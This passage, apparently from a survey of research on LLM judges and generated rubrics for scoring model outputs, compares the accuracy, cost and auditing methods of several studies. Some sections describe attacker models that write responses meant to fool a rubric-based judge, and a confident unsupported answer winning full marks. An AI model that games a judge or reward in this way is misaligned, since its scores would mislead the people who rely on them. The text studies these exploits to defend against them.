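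These judges ran in non-thinking mode, so they did not write a long chain of reasoning before answering. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B scored 67.58 percent without a rubric and 60.58 percent with a rubric it generated itself, which is 7 points lower. This is the closest comparison with a free-form judge.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in a much larger model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 percent over the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench when it judged directly, and 78.5 percent when it used rubrics it had written itself. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also found that naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench by 13 points.

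Adding a generated rubric sometimes helps. Sun and colleagues also tested five judges on RubricBench, a set of hard pairs. The judges averaged 57.4 percent without rubrics and 57.3 percent with them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 7.9 points, while a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters lost 6.1, so even a large judge can get worse.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained judges with GRPO to reason freely before giving a verdict. Adding self-written rubrics lowered the average score of a judge built on Tulu 3 8B from 55.0 to 52.8 percent over four benchmarks. The average score of a judge built on Qwen3-8B rose slightly, from 74.7 to 75.6 percent.

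### Gains and losses by type of task

The averages in *Beyond Rubrics* hide large differences between domains. This table shows how many percentage points each judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 changes when it uses rubrics from its own model or, for Rubric-ARM, from its trained partner. "Focus" tests whether the judge can find the on-topic answer.

| Judge | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety | Average |
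|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.6 | −0.9 | −8.8 | +5.6 | −37.7 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −28.5 | −6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | −4.8 | −2.5 | −6.0 | 0.0 | −21.7 | −7.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | −4.7 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +12.3 | −19.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −4.1 | −3.3 | −0.4 | +4.4 | −3.9 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −4.1 | −1.2 | +2.8 | +11.7 | −7.1 | +0.4 |

Most of the small judges' losses come from the safety domain. The average weights the five domains equally, so safety accounts for 5.7 of the 6.4 points that Qwen3-8B lost. Over the other four domains, Rubric-ARM gained 3.4 points from its rubrics.

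Qwen3-4B picked the right response to 71 percent of safety prompts without rubrics, but only 34 percent when it used its own rubrics, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A likely reason is that the rubric for a harmful request lists what a complete answer would contain, so a response that correctly refuses fails most of the list.

Factuality scores fell by 4 to 7 points for every judge. Scores on precise instructions rose for five of the six, but only 60 of that domain's 160 prompts were used for testing, because the other 100 were reserved for another experiment. The gain for Qwen3-8B therefore amounts to about three prompts, and the gain for Rubric-ARM to about seven.

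Sun and colleagues' results support the pattern for factuality and precise instructions but not for safety. When GPT-OSS-120B used its own rubrics, its score fell from 76.6 to 73.2 percent on factuality and rose from 67.5 to 70.2 on precise instructions. Its safety score rose from 83.3 to 84.4 on RewardBench 2 but fell from 91.4 to 88.1 on RewardBench. Its score on ordinary chat fell much further, from 96.1 to 80.7.

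### Why a rubric can mislead a judge

*Beyond Rubrics* analyzed 200 wrong verdicts from each domain, all by Qwen3-8B using its own rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sorted the errors using RIFT, an existing list of rubric failures. The most common problem was a missing criterion (34.2 percent), followed by criteria that were misaligned with the task or too rigid (24.1 percent).

Both problems were especially frequent in factuality, focus and safety. In mathematics and precise instructions, many errors instead occurred because the judge checked the answer badly, even though the rubric called for that check. The percentages do not measure how many errors the rubrics caused, because the sample contains only failures and Qwen3-8B would have made some of them without a rubric.

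The researchers attribute the rubric failures mainly to writing criteria without seeing the responses. Suppose a user asks for the main ingredient in chocolate, and the rubric requires a direct, complete and well-organized answer. A polished essay that names "cocoa beans and coconut oil" could satisfy all three criteria, while the short correct answer "cocoa beans" might lose marks for completeness. A writer who has read only the question has no reason to include a criterion about coconut oil, the error that should decide the comparison. Rubrics are easier to write for prompts with precise instructions, because those prompts state most of the criteria.

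They also blame the list format. A judge usually applies rubric items one by one and unconditionally, so a plain list is poorly suited to a rule such as "if the request is dangerous, prefer a refusal and ignore the other criteria". Telling the judge to treat the rubric as "merely an AI-generated reference" was not enough to prevent the errors.

Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether judges follow bad rubrics even when they would do better alone. For 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench, they generated several rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 grade each rubric on how well it captured the request and separated the better response from the worse one:

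| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

Averaged over the two judges, a poor rubric lowered performance by about 11 points and a good one raised it by about 11. The poor rubric had the larger effect on the Tulu judge, and the good one on the Qwen judge. GPT-5 used the labels when it graded, so the "good" column shows only how much good rubrics might help.

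A generated rubric can make a judge worse even when its writer has seen the responses. The rubric writer in *C2* sees both responses, yet self-written rubrics gave one judge a small gain and the other a loss. Rubrics from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the Tulu judge from 55.0 to 70.4 percent and the Qwen judge from 74.7 to 78.4 percent. But the larger model had also read both responses, so its rubrics, like the principles from DeepSeek-GRM, may partly have hinted at the winner.

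*Beyond Rubrics* rules out such hints by hiding the responses from the rubric writer. With rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-8B scored 57.01 percent on RewardBench 2, almost exactly its score with no rubric, so the better writer removed the loss but produced no gain. Even these better rubrics lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points when thinking was enabled.

### A reusable guide from 100 labelled cases

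As an alternative, *Beyond Rubrics* introduces Eval-Skill, a method that generates one guide for a whole domain and reuses it for every prompt. The guide, called a skill, contains a procedure for comparing responses and a list of principles. Each principle has a condition for when it applies, an example, and a mistake to avoid.

The method uses 100 labelled cases from the domain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking turned on, reads them in batches of four, along with earlier judgements, the correct choices and explanations of those choices. It drafts procedures from the batches, then uses the drafts to write five different procedures for the domain. The method then runs the judge with each of the five on all 100 cases, keeps the best two, and merges them to make a third.

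DeepSeek-V4-Flash then adds principles to all three, based on the judge's successes and mistakes, and merges the principles from different batches. Since merging gives uneven results, the method repeats the merge several times for the most promising guide. The version that gives the judge the highest accuracy on the 100 cases becomes the final guide, and the judge's weights stay the same throughout.

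Under the guide for Qwen3-8B, the judge must first check every claim when a question is factual. A response with an invented detail loses to one without, even if the first is more polished. The judge then considers how well each response follows instructions, and uses clear organization only to break ties. The guide also includes the warning "Do not penalize a safe refusal as evasive", which addresses the kind of error a generated rubric could easily cause.

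The researchers tested the guides on the remaining cases:

| Judge | RewardBench 2, alone | With guide | RewardBench, alone | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.80 | 67.55 | 80.38 | 85.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.04 | 70.48 | 82.39 | 86.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 67.58 | 76.58 | 90.12 | 91.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.27 | 86.78 | 89.66 | 93.75 |

Scores in the safety domain again changed greatly, but this time they improved. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 69.62 to 93.33 percent, whereas its own rubrics had lowered it to 41.14 percent.

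These gains do not show that a procedure is a better format than a rubric. Eval-Skill learns from labelled cases in the same benchmark and domain as the test, while the rubric writer gets no labels. A fair comparison would give the rubric writer the same 100 cases, but the study did not test this.

Its ablations suggest that the procedure is not essential. With a guide that had principles but no procedure, Qwen3-8B scored 69.84 percent on RewardBench 2 and 87.21 percent on RewardBench, nearly the same as with the full guide. However, the principles include conditions and examples, so they are more detailed than ordinary yes-or-no criteria.

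The guides also seem to capture preferences specific to the labels they were learned from. A guide learned from the focus domain cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factuality from about 52 percent to 41 percent. A guide learned from hard chat lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from about 94 percent to 82 percent. Reasoning guides transferred much better. The guide learned from RewardBench's reasoning pairs raised accuracy on RM-Bench mathematics from about 70 percent to 93 percent, more than the guide learned from RM-Bench mathematics itself. It might have transferred well because it contains a general procedure, such as working out the answer before reading the candidates' solutions.

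Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that labels can produce large gains with plain criteria. They built a bank of criteria from about 36,600 labelled comparisons and trained a small model to choose and weight six of them for each prompt. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8 percent on RubricBench, against 59.0 with rubrics it wrote itself. When they weighted the chosen criteria equally, accuracy fell to 64.3. Much of the gain therefore came from the learned weights. Learned criteria can still make a judge worse in cases they don't suit. They lowered the judge's safety score on RewardBench 2 from 83.3 to 72.4.

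Even with labels, Eval-Skill did not work everywhere. A single guide for all four domains of JudgeBench did not improve the two small Qwen judges. The researchers think these judges struggled to follow its many branches. On pairs of medical answers built from HealthBench, the guide raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 53.5 to 54.3 percent. The study did not use the guided judges to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

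### Free-form thinking, rubrics and cost

Letting a judge think may be a better use of extra computation than giving it a rubric. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two on RewardBench in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They ran each model with thinking turned on, and with thinking turned off plus one of four aids: a rubric, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few solved examples, or a vote over several judgements.

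These are the results for the largest model, with accuracy in percent and computation relative to plain non-thinking judging. The last two columns are simple averages over the four groups.

| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| With vote | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
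| With seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| With rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| With reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking added about 10 points at every model size. It took about 1.8 times the computation for the two larger models and 2.2 times for the smallest. Rubrics added 0.9 points for the smallest model, 3.6 for the middle one and 4.9 for the largest.

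The paper's abstract contrasts thinking with "augmentation strategies like few-shot learning" that need more than eight times as much computation. That figure comes from giving the judge seven solved examples, which add seven prompts and fourteen responses to what it reads each time, whereas rubrics added the least computation of any aid.

Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. When the researchers swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same 91.3 percent of the time with thinking and 83.4 percent without. They did not report this test for judges with rubrics.

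Thinking had the advantage except on safety, which accounted for more than half of the rubric's average gain for the largest model. *Beyond Rubrics* found heavy safety losses, but its rubrics were different. Jayarao and colleagues supplied a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and their safety rubrics state whether the correct behavior is to refuse or to help, which gives away much of the answer. A rubric writer that sees only the prompt must decide this itself, and a wrong decision can make the whole rubric penalize the right response.

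Rubrics take little compute in this study partly because they are supplied in advance. Generating one requires another model call. The full *C2* system, which writes a rubric and judges again without it if the rubric seems misleading, uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as a single free-form judgement.

Training can spread the cost of writing. If a rubric writer produces one rubric per prompt and the judge uses it for n responses, the cost per response is:

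C = J + W/n

where J is the cost of judging one response with the rubric and W is the cost of writing the rubric. With eight responses per prompt, a rubric that costs as much to write as one judgement adds only an eighth of a judgement to each. The saving disappears if the writer needs a new rubric for every pair. Checking each criterion in a separate call raises J instead, and the method of Sun and colleagues makes six such calls per pair.

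An Eval-Skill guide typically takes one to two hours to produce on one or two GPUs. After that, the only overhead is the extra text the judge reads. A language model reads faster than it writes because it can process a whole prompt in parallel but must generate its output one token at a time. Computation counts like those of Jayarao and colleagues don't include the delay from generating tokens one by one.

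### Rubrics that add information

Generated rubrics can beat free-form reasoning when the task is mainly to follow instructions. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of yes-or-no checklist written by GPT-4o. Eight judges evaluated 885 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following, ten times each. In the baseline, the judges had no checklist and gave their reasons before a verdict. Six of the eight did better with any of the six kinds of checklist than with none.

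In most cases, a stronger model than the judge wrote the checklist, which may have helped. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated free-form verdicts disagreed. This produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist. It produced no significant improvement when the judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, which is closer to the way many training systems use a judge.

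A generated rubric produced a larger gain in web search. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a judge that compares two sets of search results for Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. On 2,000 comparisons, the judge agreed with human verdicts 68.7 percent of the time when it scored usefulness directly and 79.3 percent with a generated rubric. The people also considered timeliness and authority, so the rubric probably brought the judge closer to their standard. Removing the negative criteria, which describe faults, lowered agreement to 72.8 percent, a bigger drop than from any other change to the rubric.

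Human-written rubrics often help for the same reason. On RubricBench, they raised GPT-OSS-120B to 83.1 percent. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges agreed about equally well with a full official rubric (reliability 0.880) as with only the official answer (0.888). For those questions, the answer apparently mattered more than the list of criteria.

Even a human-written rubric can perform badly. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys evaluated AI-written legal work at three intended levels of quality. Rankings from direct comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, but rankings from rubric scores averaged only 0.150. The attorneys compared pairs without a rubric but scored single documents with one, so the gap may not be due to the rubric alone. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers,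 adds that nobody had checked the rubrics against graded work. Rubrics can also be combined with direct comparison. *SoK* reports that a pairwise judge with a rubric did as well as pointwise rubric grading on American law exams.

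## How can one tell whether a rubric is good?

A good rubric helps a judge reach the right verdict and makes it hard for a bad response to score well. Researchers test accuracy by giving the same judge different rubrics, and resistance to abuse by having a model attack the rubric. The two kinds of test can give different results. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audited reusable rubrics that gave judges nearly the same preference accuracy, but an attacker fooled the judges far more often under some rubrics than others. Researchers also compare a rubric with one written by an expert, or check its wording for known faults, but these checks predict a judge's accuracy only weakly.

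### Expert criteria as a yardstick

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 hard pairs of responses from existing datasets, including PPE and RewardBench 2. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated.
- The worse response looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident.
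- The right choice depends on flaws in the reasoning, not just on the final answer. To find such pairs, the researchers had judge models reason about the responses and kept those that showed at least two reasoning errors.

Two annotators then independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each rubric has 2 to 10 criteria, usually 4 to 6. Some cover things the user did not mention, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

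Zhang and colleagues ran each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, and with the expert rubric. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
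| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges did 22 to 28 points better with expert criteria than with their own, and the gap was about as wide for the stronger judges as for GPT-4o-mini. In some of the errors that remained with expert criteria, the judge misapplied a sound criterion.

More computation did not help. When the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7 and 57.5 percent. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Yet Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with only two criteria drawn at random from the expert rubric. Sun and colleagues later closed nearly all of the gap for GPT-OSS-120B, but with criteria learned from labelled comparisons.

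A model-written rubric can go wrong by missing what the prompt leaves out. In one prompt, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The expert criteria require the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it passes a response that assumes 3 percent and fails one that asks for the rate.

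Safety prompts had a similar problem. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the right response to 34 percent of them without a rubric, 31 percent with its own criteria and 95 percent with the expert's. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

People also judge less accurately with poor criteria than with good ones. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92 percent of the time with expert criteria and 61 percent with criteria written by Gemini. Gemini itself was right 83 percent of the time with the expert criteria and 54 percent with the Gemini-written ones. The researchers did not report how well people did without a rubric.

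### What the gap does and does not show

The gap between a judge's results with its own rubrics and with expert rubrics is strong evidence that the content of the criteria matters, because the judge and the format stay the same. It is not evidence that a rubric beats free-form reasoning. Testing that would require giving the free-form judge the same expert advice, perhaps as a paragraph of prose.

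The no-rubric results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe this condition as a verdict without explicit reasoning, but the prompt they print includes an instruction to reason first. If the judges gave verdicts without reasoning, the baseline is not a free-form judge, and the gain from a self-written rubric might have come from writing anything before the verdict. If the judges followed the printed prompt, they were free-form judges, and writing a rubric added only 1.6 to 4.4 points for the five strongest. The standard error of a single score on this benchmark is about 1.5 points. Sun and colleagues tested other judges on the same pairs and found no average gain.

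The choice of pairs also lowers the no-rubric scores. Two of the judges did worse than guessing, probably because the researchers sought out pairs in which the worse response looks more impressive. On such pairs, anything that draws attention away from length and polish will help. A rubric may help less on ordinary pairs, where the better-looking response is often the better one.

Zhang and colleagues also compare ordinary reward models and judges, most of which scored between 39 and 51 percent, with rubric-based systems, which scored up to about 58 percent. The gap partly reflects the choice of base model. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rubric-based score, but it scored less than two points lower without a rubric. The ordinary group also includes RM-R1, which writes its own rubric for chat requests and scored 44.6 percent. FARE, a judge with only 20 billion parameters and no rubric, scored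 54.5 percent and beat half of the eight rubric-based set-ups.

### Recall, hallucination rate and structural F1

RubricBench can also score the criteria themselves. Suppose the expert rubric has M criteria and the generated rubric has K. Let H be the number of expert criteria that match at least one generated criterion, and U the number of generated criteria that match none of the expert's. Then:

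Rubric recall = H / M

Hallucination rate = U / K

Structural F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), where precision = 1 − hallucination rate

A language model decides which criteria match, counting two as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Human annotators agreed with the model on 79 percent of a sample of 200 generated criteria.

The rubric for the school letter had three criteria: under 50 words, words a ten-year-old knows, and the letter's main point. Suppose an expert wrote four: under 50 words, simple words, a statement that the school is closed on Monday, and no invented facts. The expert's first two criteria have a match, so recall is 50 percent. "Gives the letter's main point" is broader than the expert's criterion about Monday, so it matches nothing. The hallucination rate is therefore one in three, and structural F1 is 57 percent.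 But the unmatched criterion is sensible, so "hallucination" is a misleading name for it.

Zhang and colleagues measured five published methods of generating rubrics:

| Method | Structural F1 | Recall (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 38.3 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 38.2 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 14.6 |
| OpenRubric | 31.5 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 15.4 |
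| Auto-Rubric | 28.3 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 13.2 |
| TICK | 24.8 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 6.3 |

Low recall is a weakness, since even the best method missed nearly half of what the experts required. The hallucination rates are less alarming than they look because they count every criterion that doesn't match one of the expert's. If an expert lists five criteria, a rubric of 15 that recovers each of them once still has a hallucination rate of 67 percent. Most unmatched criteria are probably extra detail rather than nonsense, since Claude Haiku 4.5, when rating criteria directly, gave the lowest rating for necessity to only 17.9 percent of the model-written ones, compared with 10.1 percent of the experts'.

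Similarity to an expert rubric is also a poor guide to accuracy. CheckEval has a higher structural F1 than OpenRubric but was less accurate with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge (53.8 versus 57.8 percent). *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics closer to human ones do not necessarily lead to better evaluation.

Other tests look at how a rubric scores responses, so a rubric can do well even if it is worded differently from an expert's. *GenRubric* (2026) takes 700 prompts with expert rubrics, collects responses from eight models, and checks whether a generated rubric ranks the responses in the same order as the expert's. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes an easier test, which checks whether the rubric scores a human-written response higher than a response written to suit another prompt's rubric.

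### Looking for known faults

Even without an expert rubric for comparison, one can check the criteria for common mistakes. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) developed the list of failures that *Beyond Rubrics* used to classify wrong verdicts. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five sources, two human-written and three model-written. They revised the list after each of four rounds, stopping when they found no new kind of failure. Their labels agreed 87 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.64.

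The list has eight failure modes. The last two columns give the percentage of rubrics with each fault:

| Failure mode | Meaning | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses vague terms with no objective standard | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one criterion | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Ungrounded | Requires a fact check but supplies no facts or limits | 42.1 | 46.7 |
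| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong goal or is needlessly strict | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out an expected requirement | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 26.3 | 23.3 |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to responses of different quality | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Hackable | Makes a top score easy without real improvement | 0.0 | 13.3 |

Model-written rubrics were more often vague and bundled, while human-written ones were more often misaligned or too strict. The rubrics came from different datasets, though, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

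The most common faults in a rubric are not necessarily the most harmful. Subjective wording was the most frequent problem in model-written rubrics here, but *Beyond Rubrics* found that missing criteria were the most common cause of its judge's wrong verdicts. Qi and colleagues found an average of 3.66 faults per rubric when the judge disagreed with people and 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation between the number of faults and disagreement was only 0.16, so counting faults is a poor way to tell whether a particular verdict is right.

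Automatic detection works unevenly. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the list and compared its labels with the experts', again using F1 scores. It scored zero for hackable rubrics and 0.86 for subjective wording, but subjective wording is so common that flagging every rubric would score about 0.85.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the list to medical benchmarks, may help explain this. It notes that a reader can spot vague, bundled or ungrounded wording in a single criterion, but has to consider the whole rubric to see whether it is hackable or missing something.

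In further experiments with the list, Qi and colleagues deliberately introduced one kind of fault at a time into expert-written rubrics. They took 17 measurements of each rubric, including how essential a panel considered each criterion. A simple classifier using these measurements identified the kind of fault 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for a strong language model asked directly and 12.5 percent for guessing.

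Merging several criteria into one makes a rubric worse, but in the experiments it raised the average relevance score because each merged criterion covers more of the task. A rubric writer trained to maximize relevance could therefore learn to merge its criteria.

Weights can be wrong even when every criterion is sound. In 10 of 48 expert rubrics, the weights tended to be higher for criteria that the panel rated as less essential.

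### Do different judges apply the criteria in the same way?

A training team may replace its judge or check it against another, so criteria should mean the same thing to different models. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria for whole tasks rather than for individual prompts. The tasks were open-ended dialogue, chat answers, news summaries and biomedical summaries. For two of them, other models then scored the same texts using criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.3.

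The main measure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than between the judges. A value of 1 means full agreement.

On dialogue, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and from 0.40 (creativity) to 0.78 (depth) for GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion from either model, including accuracy and relevance.

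Even when the models used human-written criteria for the biomedical summaries, their scores barely followed human scores, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue. The poor biomedical result may therefore not be due to the criteria. The models probably lacked the knowledge to check the summaries, and rewording the criteria would not fix that. Newer models may do better, since the study used GPT-4o and others of its generation.

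High agreement between judges can also be misleading. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) analyzed 105,600 evaluations by three frontier judges and found that sharing only the structure of a rubric restored 62 percent of their total agreement. Judges can therefore agree because their rubrics have the same structure, even if those rubrics miss what matters.

### Auditing the judge that a rubric creates

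Roy and colleagues at Amazon treat a rubric and a judge as a single measuring instrument, because the same model gives different scores with a different rubric. In their example, a rubric requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer about a shop's return policy. A judge using it might reward a fluent answer with an invented 60-day limit when the real limit is 30 days.

PReMISE both generates reusable rubrics from preference data and audits rubrics from any source. The audit covers four properties:

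- Structure: whether each criterion is clear, consistent, limited to one behaviour and possible to check.
- Reliability: whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether paraphrasing the rubric changes the scores.
- Preference fit: whether the rubric applies to the prompts and helps the judge predict human choices.
- Robustness: whether a response can score highly while violating the purpose of the criterion.

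To test robustness, an attacker model reads a criterion and writes responses meant to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A separate verifier, which sees neither the score nor the attack strategy, decides whether each high-scoring response is a real exploit. The result is the verified fool rate:

VFR = (number of attacks that score at least 7 and that the verifier confirms) / (number of attacks)

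The researchers made 500 attacks per criterion. This table gives averages over four preference datasets, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when judges fully agree:

| Rubric source | Agreement between judges | Verified fool rate (%) | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
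| PReMISE, original | 0.531 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| PReMISE, edited against exploits | 0.519 | 36.0 | 64.9 |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0 | 68.2 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7 | 68.7 |

No source was best on every measure. AutoRule and AgentEval gave judges the same preference accuracy, but attackers fooled the AutoRule judge about one and a half times as often, which a developer measuring only accuracy would have missed. Attackers fooled judges using Auto-Rubric least often, but those judges also agreed with each other least, and on average only 3 percent of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a given prompt.

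Editing the PReMISE rubrics to guard against exploits cut the fool rate by about 10 points and hardly changed agreement or accuracy. Keeping only the criteria that favored the responses people preferred raised accuracy to 68.6 percent, but the fool rate stayed at 43.2 percent, so accuracy and robustness seem to need separate fixes.

The fool rates are approximate. Human annotators who checked the verifier confirmed 72.7 percent of the exploits it reported, so some of the reported exploits were acceptable responses. The attacker will also have missed some real exploits. A carefully selected rubric does not always beat having no rubric. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the version of PReMISE selected for preference fit did worse than the no-rubric baseline.

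### Attacking a generated rubric as a reward

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on questions that have no honest definite answer. Each of its 169 impossible tasks has a small packet of documents and a question that pushes for a conclusion the documents do not support. A hidden certificate lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The benchmark also has 48 answerable tasks, so that researchers can check whether a rubric simply rewards refusal.

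One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The packet contains no prevention trials and no such probability. But a rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0 percent, on the grounds that no trials exist. An attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining the lack of evidence scored 36.

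The test has four steps. A rubric writer reads the question and documents and produces a rubric. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Claude Opus 5, acting as a verifier, checks the attack against the certificate. For attack a*, honest answer a₀ and rubric R, the rubric counts as exploited if:

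J(a*, R) ≥ J(a₀, R), and a* violates the certificate

Among eleven rubric writers, the share of rubrics that attackers exploited on 150 tasks ranged from 8 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 26 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36 to 98 percent. On those same 45 tasks, attackers never exploited rubrics that followed the certificates. This result partly follows from the setup, because the certificates also define what counts as a violation, but it shows that a judge can score these tasks safely when the criteria are right.

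Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. On the 45 hard tasks, the rate fell from 36 to 22 percent for Claude Opus 5 and from 67 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. With so few tasks, the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

A single rubric per task gives an unstable result. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks, attackers could exploit some of the six but not others.

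The choice of verifier matters even more. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only the model that checked for violations. The exploitation rate was 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 5, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two verifiers flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, but nobody knows which verifier is most accurate. The rates are therefore better for comparing rubric writers under one verifier than for estimating how often rubrics fail in practice.

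The main experiment compares rubrics only with other rubrics, so it does not show whether a free-form judge would also reward a confident answer of 0.0 percent or would detect that the evidence does not support one.

### What each test can detect

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RubricBench | Criteria that lead a judge to the wrong choice | Weaknesses that none of the test pairs expose |
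| Recall and structural F1 | Requirements that an expert listed and the rubric lacks | The value of good criteria that the expert left out |
| RIFT | Faults that a reader can see in the rubric | Whether a fault changes any verdict |
| GER-Eval | Criteria that models apply differently | Mistakes that all the models share |
| PReMISE | Rubrics that are accurate but easy to fool | Exploits that the attacker does not find |
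| ImpossibleRubrics | Rubrics that reward unsupported conclusions | Failures on ordinary, answerable tasks |

The rubric for the school letter gives a perfect score to a summary with an invented promise of ice cream, and only some of these tests would catch that flaw. Judges would probably agree on the score, so a test of agreement would miss the flaw. Recall would reveal it only if the expert had thought to forbid invented details, and preference accuracy would reveal it only if one of the test summaries contained an invented detail. An attacker looking for a misleading summary that scores well would probably find the flaw within a few attempts.

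## How can better criteria be generated?

A rubric writer produces better criteria if it can see responses to the prompt, or learn from pairs in which the better response is marked. Criteria written from the prompt alone tend to describe good answers in general, so two competing responses often meet all of them. But when the writer sees responses, its criteria can pick up the habits of the models that wrote them. Most of the studies do not include a free-form judge with access to the same responses or labels, so they are better evidence on how to improve a rubric than on whether a judge needs one.

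### Fixed and prompt-specific criteria

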